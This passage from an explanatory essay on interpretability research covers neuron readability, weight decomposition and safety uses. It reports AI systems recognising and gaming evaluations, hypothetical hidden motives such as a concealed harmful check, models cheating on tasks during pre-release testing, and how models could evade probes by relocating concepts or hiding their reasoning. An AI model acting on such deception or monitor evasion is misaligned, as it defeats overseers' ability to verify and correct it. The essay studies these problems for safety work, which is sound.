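He retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping the size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. In his most informative experiment, he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that the small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has neurons for many kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect the small versions to combine more unrelated things instead.

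There is some evidence against using ordinary neurons as units. In the dense layer that Korznikov and colleagues trained to imitate a larger sparse one, a single neuron combined body parts with expressions of time, which are hard to see as one broad concept. But because that layer was trained to copy another, it may have had less freedom than an ordinary layer to group similar things together.

Another difficulty is that people easily find a common theme after the fact. Hyperdimensional's sympathetic essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then explains that Italy manufactures or grows all of them. The theme is satisfying, but someone could probably find one for many random lists. To test it, a researcher would have to check whether the neuron also responds to Italian products that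 were not on the list, and whether it responds to similar products from elsewhere.

### How many neurons are readable

The percentages in the debate come from three different exercises.

| Model and year | Neurons examined | Share readable | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 | 1.7% | a short explanation by GPT-4 accounts for over half the variance in activation |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | random sample of 500 | about 70% | one main meaning |
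| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | preliminary audits | about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The figure for Qwen3-32B counts "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4%. He says results were similar in models with trillions of parameters.

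Cammarata himself worked on the 2023 project at OpenAI. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 neurons met the project's standard, which is much harder to meet than having one main meaning. Suppose that in every 1,000 tokens, a neuron has a value of 10 on one token, always a mention of the Titanic, and a value of 1 on 100 others, about sea voyages and steam engines. The squared values add up to 100 for each group. The label "Titanic" fits every strong activation but accounts for only half the squared total, so the neuron would be borderline by the 2023 standard, though it would easily pass the 2026 one.

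Better tools presumably account for some of the rise from 1.7% to 70%, but we can't know how much until both results are judged by the same standard. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is a solid contribution, also warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Sampling error matters less, since an estimate from a sample of 500 would usually be within about four percentage points of the true share.

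Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. Cammarata concedes part of this in a note, saying that the share of single-meaning neurons depends on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as one thing. He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. As of 19 October, he and his colleagues had not yet published their technical results, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

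### Weak activations in combination

Nanda's more basic objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a standard. He worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. An example in the Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world.

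A less dramatic version shows how this could happen. Suppose 20 neurons each have a value of 10 on their own topic, such as the Titanic or socks, and a value of 2 on sarcastic remarks. A later neuron adds up the 20 values and computes ReLU(sum − 30).

| Text | Values of the 20 neurons | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| About the Titanic | one at 10, the rest at 0 | 0 |
| Sarcastic remark | all at 2 | 10 |
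| Sarcastic remark, one neuron ablated | 19 at 2 | 8 |
| Sarcastic remark, values below 5 set to zero | all at 0 | 0 |

All 20 labels are correct for the strongest activations, but none mentions sarcasm, even though the later neuron gets all its information about sarcasm from these neurons. Ablating them one at a time would do little to reveal this, because each has only a modest effect.

Methods that label a neuron differently can both miss this. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes an automatic system that takes the texts on which a neuron is highly active and sorts them into separate concepts. It might give the cat-and-car neuron two labels where Cammarata gives it one, but it would not use the weak activations. Setting weak activations to zero throughout a model, as in the last row of the table, would be a more direct test. If the model's predictions hardly changed, labels based on strong activations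 would be enough for most purposes.

Cammarata has looked at some weak activations and says they are usually for things related to what the neuron mainly responds to. A neuron that responds to Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. This suggests that each neuron has a coherent meaning, but it doesn't show what weak activations do in combination. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question.

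His best answer is that explanations of different neurons constrain one another. In the example, anyone studying the later neuron would see that it responds to sarcasm even though none of its inputs has a label related to sarcasm, and would recheck those inputs for what the labels had missed. This is a good reason to study whole networks instead of isolated neurons. But it works only if researchers have explained most of the neighbouring neurons and can follow the connections between them, and even the agreement circuits have about 100,000 connections. However readable the neurons are, some of those connections may be accidental interference, because the neurons' output directions have to overlap.

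Other researchers doubt that readable neurons would bring a full explanation much closer. According to a *Media Monitor* summary, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. In the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. His standard is presumably much stricter than Cammarata's and closer to the one ARC used for AlgZoo, where descriptions of several neurons were not enough to estimate a small network's accuracy.

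## What better decomposition would change for safety

How much of a model people need to understand depends on what they want to do with that understanding. Researchers hope better decomposition will have four uses in safety work, each requiring something different of the parts it produces.

| Use | Property the parts need | Simpler tools that do some of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Telling apart motives that produce the same behaviour | Completeness: the list of parts leaves out nothing relevant | Probes, steering vectors |
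| Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Global validity: the explanation holds beyond the inputs used to find it | Tests on more varied inputs |
| Editing a model with known side effects | Faithfulness: the network really computes with these parts | Fine-tuning |
| Seeing what a training step taught | Faithfulness, and pieces that cover most of the change in the weights | Tests before and after training |

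### Motives behind the same behaviour

Two models can behave the same way in every test but for different reasons. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu of ARC gave the example of an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. It never could in training, so it harms nobody, just like an AI that never considers murder. After deployment, it may encounter a situation where it could get away with it.

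*Returning to ARC* argues that training could even strengthen such motives. AI systems already recognise that people are evaluating them, and one that simply wanted to be widely deployed would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. If training happened to push a capable model towards such a goal, its scores would improve, and further training would reinforce the goal. The argument isn't evidence that this has happened, but it explains why researchers want to look at more than behaviour.

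Researchers can find a hidden motive with an incomplete list of a model's parts, but they can't rule one out. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, has written that many people, perhaps most, valued SAEs as a step towards *enumerative safety*, which means listing everything a model represents and confirming that none of it is dangerous. Existing lists are far from complete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the list covered at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

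Some methods would leave out the murder check however long their lists became. If a "no" from the check leaves the AI's output unchanged, removing the check never changes the output in training, so VPD would give it an importance of zero on every training input. An SAE might pick it up, because it learns to reconstruct what is in the activations whether or not the output depends on it.

Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But they knew the model had a flaw, whereas someone who searches an ordinary model and finds nothing doesn't know whether to keep looking.

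The most practical result so far came from a much simpler tool, a single vector. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to roughly 8%, and SAEs did no better than this vector.

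The researchers had therefore distinguished good behaviour in general from good behaviour that depends on recognising a test, without decomposing the model. However, the 8% figure is less certain than it looks, because subtracting a vector can disrupt a model in other ways. Google DeepMind's team says a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of being tested and not from side effects of the intervention.

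### Inputs unlike the tests

Good behaviour in testing is some evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but Xu points out that nothing guarantees it. On the MATS page, Sharkey presents reverse engineering as one of the few ways to get assurance about how a model will generalise, especially once AI systems are far more capable than people.

For this use, an explanation has to hold on inputs other than those used to find it. A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether this might be impossible, since small regions that together cover all the relevant data might each have a correct explanation, with no single explanation that works for all of them. Researchers would then have to start again whenever a model received a new kind of input. VPD requires that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, which is meant to prevent this problem, but its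 language-model decomposition only partly meets that requirement.

Circuits have led to a few correct predictions, such as the bracket circuit's failure on long lists. Bushnaq and colleagues report a more modest case from their decomposed model. On the text "< u , v", the model's search for an opening bracket did not seem to depend on the comma, so they wondered whether the model would also predict a closing bracket straight after "u". A closing bracket was its top prediction there, but with a probability of 12% instead of 55%. The model did not predict one straight after the comma. The decomposition suggested the correct top prediction after "u", but the researchers explained the lower probability and the effect of the comma only after seeing them.

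These inputs also differ from the original by only a few tokens. Safety researchers worry about much larger differences, and about behaviour that almost never occurs in ordinary data. A mechanism that mattered fully, but on only one token in ten million, such as a response to a secret password, would fall below VPD's one-in-a-million cutoff for live pieces. Searching the data for rare cases would help, but researchers would need some idea of what to search for.

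A wrong explanation of the mechanism can also lead to worse predictions than no explanation at all. Many of the pronoun circuits that Drori found by pruning would have led people to expect errors that the model mostly didn't make.

Google DeepMind's team expected SAE latents to cope better with unfamiliar data than simple probes, because people could interpret the latents, but the probes did better. An alternative is to test the model on a wider range of inputs. This finds many failures without a theory of the model's parts, but it can't cover every input, and it is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

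### Editing emoticons

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to edit a language model's weights by hand. They wanted the model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face by predicting the letter "o" after the emoticon's first character, such as the colon in ":)". They couldn't just change what the model predicts after every colon, semicolon, equals sign or letter X, because these characters have many other uses, which the model had to keep treating as before.

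The researchers found six pieces in the output matrix of the third layer's MLP that respond to the first characters of emoticons. These pieces are inactive or nearly inactive elsewhere, including on the same characters in other contexts. They chose one of the six pieces and changed only the direction in which it writes.

A piece reads along v and writes along u, so on an activation x it outputs (v · x)u. Let e be the vector of length 1 that points along the output weights for the token "o". Adding a multiple of e to the residual stream raises the score of "o". The edit replaced u with −αe, where α sets the strength:

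- before: (v · x)u
- after: −α(v · x)e

The minus sign is there because v · x is negative when this piece is active. If α is 3 and v · x is −2 on a colon that begins an emoticon, the edited piece adds 6e to the stream, which strongly favours "o". If v · x is 0 on a colon in a recipe, the piece adds nothing.

As intended, the edit made the model give "o" a higher probability on the tokens where the piece matters. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the edited model's predictions with the original's on the 20 tokens before and after each of these tokens, and on text from the whole dataset with these tokens left out.

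They compared the hand edit with LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning, applied to the same matrix. They trained LoRA to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to leave the predictions on the surrounding 20 tokens on each side unchanged. For a given probability of "o":

| Compared with the hand edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | smaller | not smaller |
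| LoRA trained on 947 examples | smaller | smaller |

Fine-tuning with enough examples beat the hand edit on both measures. The hand edit needed no training examples, which could be an advantage when good examples are hard to collect. VPD also helped LoRA a little, because the researchers chose the training examples by finding tokens where the VPD piece mattered. For emoticons, though, a simple text search could have found suitable examples.

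Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, so they describe the example as "cherry picked". They also used the first readable editing technique they tried. The single layer after the edited one may cause some of the side effects by reacting to the added vector. They suggest choosing a direction that disturbs this layer less, or letting LoRA train only the read or write directions of chosen pieces.

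The test also doesn't show that the model now completes *every* emoticon with "o". It measured success only on tokens where the edited piece matters, and the other five pieces kept their original directions. If the model relies on one of those five for some emoticons, the test would leave those emoticons out.

A safety edit would be much harder. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon requires finding every piece involved, probably in many layers, as well as any backup that takes over afterwards. Users may also try to get around the edit, which nobody did when the smiling emoticons were removed. According to Google DeepMind's team, SAEs have done poorly at making models forget things. When Cao and colleagues edited a larger model, only about 5% of the change fell on the feature they intended to alter, so edits need to become much more precise.

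Researchers would also have to measure side effects differently, because an average across the dataset does not distinguish small changes on every token from large changes on a few. An average change of 0.001 per token could mean a tiny change on every token, or a change of 1 on one token in a thousand and none on the rest. The first is probably harmless, but the second could include a few inputs where the model has become dangerous.

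Amodei hopes that looking inside models will eventually let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. For now, the emoticon edit shows that editing a piece found by VPD can change one narrow behaviour in a small model.

### What a training step taught

A training step changes the weights slightly, and developers usually find out what the model learned by testing it afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest examining the weight change directly, by expressing it in terms of the pieces of the network already found by decomposition.

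Suppose a matrix has two pieces. One reads input 1 and writes to output 1, and the other reads input 2 and writes to output 2. A training step adds the following to the matrix:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| To output 2 | 0 | −0.1 |

The step strengthened the first piece by 0.2 and weakened the second by 0.1. It also created a connection from input 2 to output 1 that belongs to neither piece. If researchers knew that the first piece detected flattery and the second detected factual errors, they could see from this step that the model was becoming more responsive to flattery before its behaviour changed noticeably.

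Bushnaq and colleagues propose this as future work and have not tested it. They also suggest decomposing only the change fine-tuning makes to the weights, which might be much simpler than decomposing the whole model.

The unexplained part of each training step could be large. The decomposed matrices contain about 28 million weights but only about 10,000 live pieces, so strengthening and weakening those pieces can produce at most about one in 2,800 of the independent ways the weights could change. Real training steps are far from random, so they may line up with existing pieces much better than this ratio suggests. If they don't, most of what the model learned would appear as new, unlabeled connections, perhaps especially when training teaches something new.

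Goodfire has a more ambitious plan, *intentional design*, in which developers would use interpretability to steer training while it happens. Its essay compares current training to driving a bus by looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror and turning the wheel once every few hours. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this plan, but the comparison is fair in that tests can mislead developers about what training has done. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after training would have suggested that training had removed its misaligned behaviour, but training had also taught the model to recognise tests.

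Simpler methods already help work out what fine-tuning taught a model. Google DeepMind's team lists this among the successes of interpretability, and attributes these successes to useful but very incomplete understanding.

### Full understanding or partial methods

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. Neel Nanda described the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses a problem that matters for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and finds a *proxy task*, a measurable version of the problem that researchers can study in current models. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if these fail.

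The team's experience with SAEs was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but did not know what a somewhat lower error would make possible. It learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks.

The team also doubts that full reverse engineering will be possible soon. Models now act over many steps and call other software, which makes their algorithms more complicated, and self-repair makes it harder to interpret experiments that remove parts of a model. There is also no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become efficient enough to use at the frontier. The team doesn't rule out success with more time, but it wants work that produces benefits within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would be useful if AGI arrives in two to five years.

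Leo Gao draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the prospect of AGI. Future models will probably differ a great deal from current ones, so he wants knowledge that carries over. If developers understand why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on later models, or they are at least more likely to notice before it fails. He compares working without that understanding to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears, without knowing when it will return. Gao, who was giving his personal view and not that of OpenAI's team, thinks that even methods too expensive for frontier models could be steps toward making those models interpretable. For example, a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

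The commenter on Gao's essay who thought that hidden structure puts full understanding out of reach also saw little reason to call the work "ambitious" rather than "pragmatic" if Gao settles for answers that are only much more reliable than those from other methods. This is a fair criticism of the label but a weaker one of the research, since an explanation can be worth having without being certain.

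Another commenter defended the ambitious approach by arguing that simpler methods tend to stop working once developers rely on them. Many safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then select or train models to reduce it, which also favours models that hide the signal. Suppose developers train 100 models, 20 of which are deceptive, and a probe catches 18 of the 20 with no false alarms. If they discard those 18, only 2 of the remaining 82 are deceptive, but the probe can't detect those two, so running it again won't help.

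Training directly against the probe is worse, because every step pushes the model towards whatever the probe misses. As Astral Codex Ten describes, if a probe looks for a concept along one direction and training penalises activity there, the model can store the concept along another direction and keep using it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the concept helps the model do its task and training keeps whatever works. Another commenter worried that, in the worst case, a model could in effect encrypt its thoughts so that outside observers couldn't read them.

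The defender thought that full understanding might be more robust to this kind of concealment, and would also let developers correct a fault at its source. That seems plausible if researchers can decompose the model again after training and find where the concept has moved. But if developers used the decomposition in training to penalise certain pieces, the model might learn to do the same thing with pieces that look harmless. Nobody has shown that VPD or any other decomposition would withstand this better than a probe.

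Google DeepMind's team accepts a correct prediction about a model as a proxy task, so both sides would count the bracket circuit's predicted failure as progress. They disagree mainly about how long to support work that has not yet produced results on such tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete with methods that skip this work. The research that survives may then be whatever scored well, even if it explained little. Google DeepMind's team is aware of a related danger. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and still miss strategic deception.

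For problems people can already name in current models, the evidence favours simple partial methods. There is much less evidence about whether those methods will keep working on later models, and Gao's case depends on that. One could test this by fixing a fault in one model by steering it, fixing the same fault using an explanation of its cause, and seeing which fix still works on the next model.

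### Internal methods in safety assessments

The use of internal methods is clearest in two assessments of Anthropic's models, which both used simple methods to address the same question. The assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used steering vectors. The 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used a linear probe, according to Astral Codex Ten's account of the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model).

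Anthropic put Mythos in situations where cheating on a task was tempting, and it did suspiciously well. The researchers built a probe for the concept of being in a test and ran it during each experiment. According to the probe, Mythos recognised a test 8 to 17% of the time. They then suppressed the concept to see how the model's behaviour would change.

The range of 8 to 17% depends on how accurate the probe is. Astral Codex Ten points out that a probe can be biased towards the contexts its makers thought of, and that a model may represent one idea along several directions. If the probe missed half the cases and raised no false alarms, the true range would be 16 to 34%. A more complete decomposition could show whether the model has other representations of being in a test.

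In both assessments, the internal method helped Anthropic decide how far to trust its behavioural tests. This was useful because a 0% rate of misalignment could otherwise have looked like good news. But checking behavioural tests is a narrower role than deciding from a model's internals whether the model is safe to release.

Other internal methods have mostly helped researchers form hypotheses. Google DeepMind's team credits SAEs with helping to extract a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. It also values Anthropic's circuit studies for showing which factors drove a particular response. Newer tools, such as NLAs, describe a model's activations in words. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the description may include thoughts the model never had. Such an error might prompt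 further checks and do little harm, but a fluent, innocent description of a dangerous model could be worse than no description.

In 2025, Amodei went much further, aiming for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His longer-term aim was a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again. He expected such scans to become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models, and would "bet strongly" on having a reliable version within five to ten years.

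The probe for Mythos tests for one thing researchers already knew to look for, whereas a scan would also have to find problems nobody had thought of. With 2027 only months away, the first goal looks very hard to reach with these methods. The deadline for the longer-term bet is between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to judge. Amodei was worried about the timing because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

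He also thought it too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. He proposed instead that companies should have to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.
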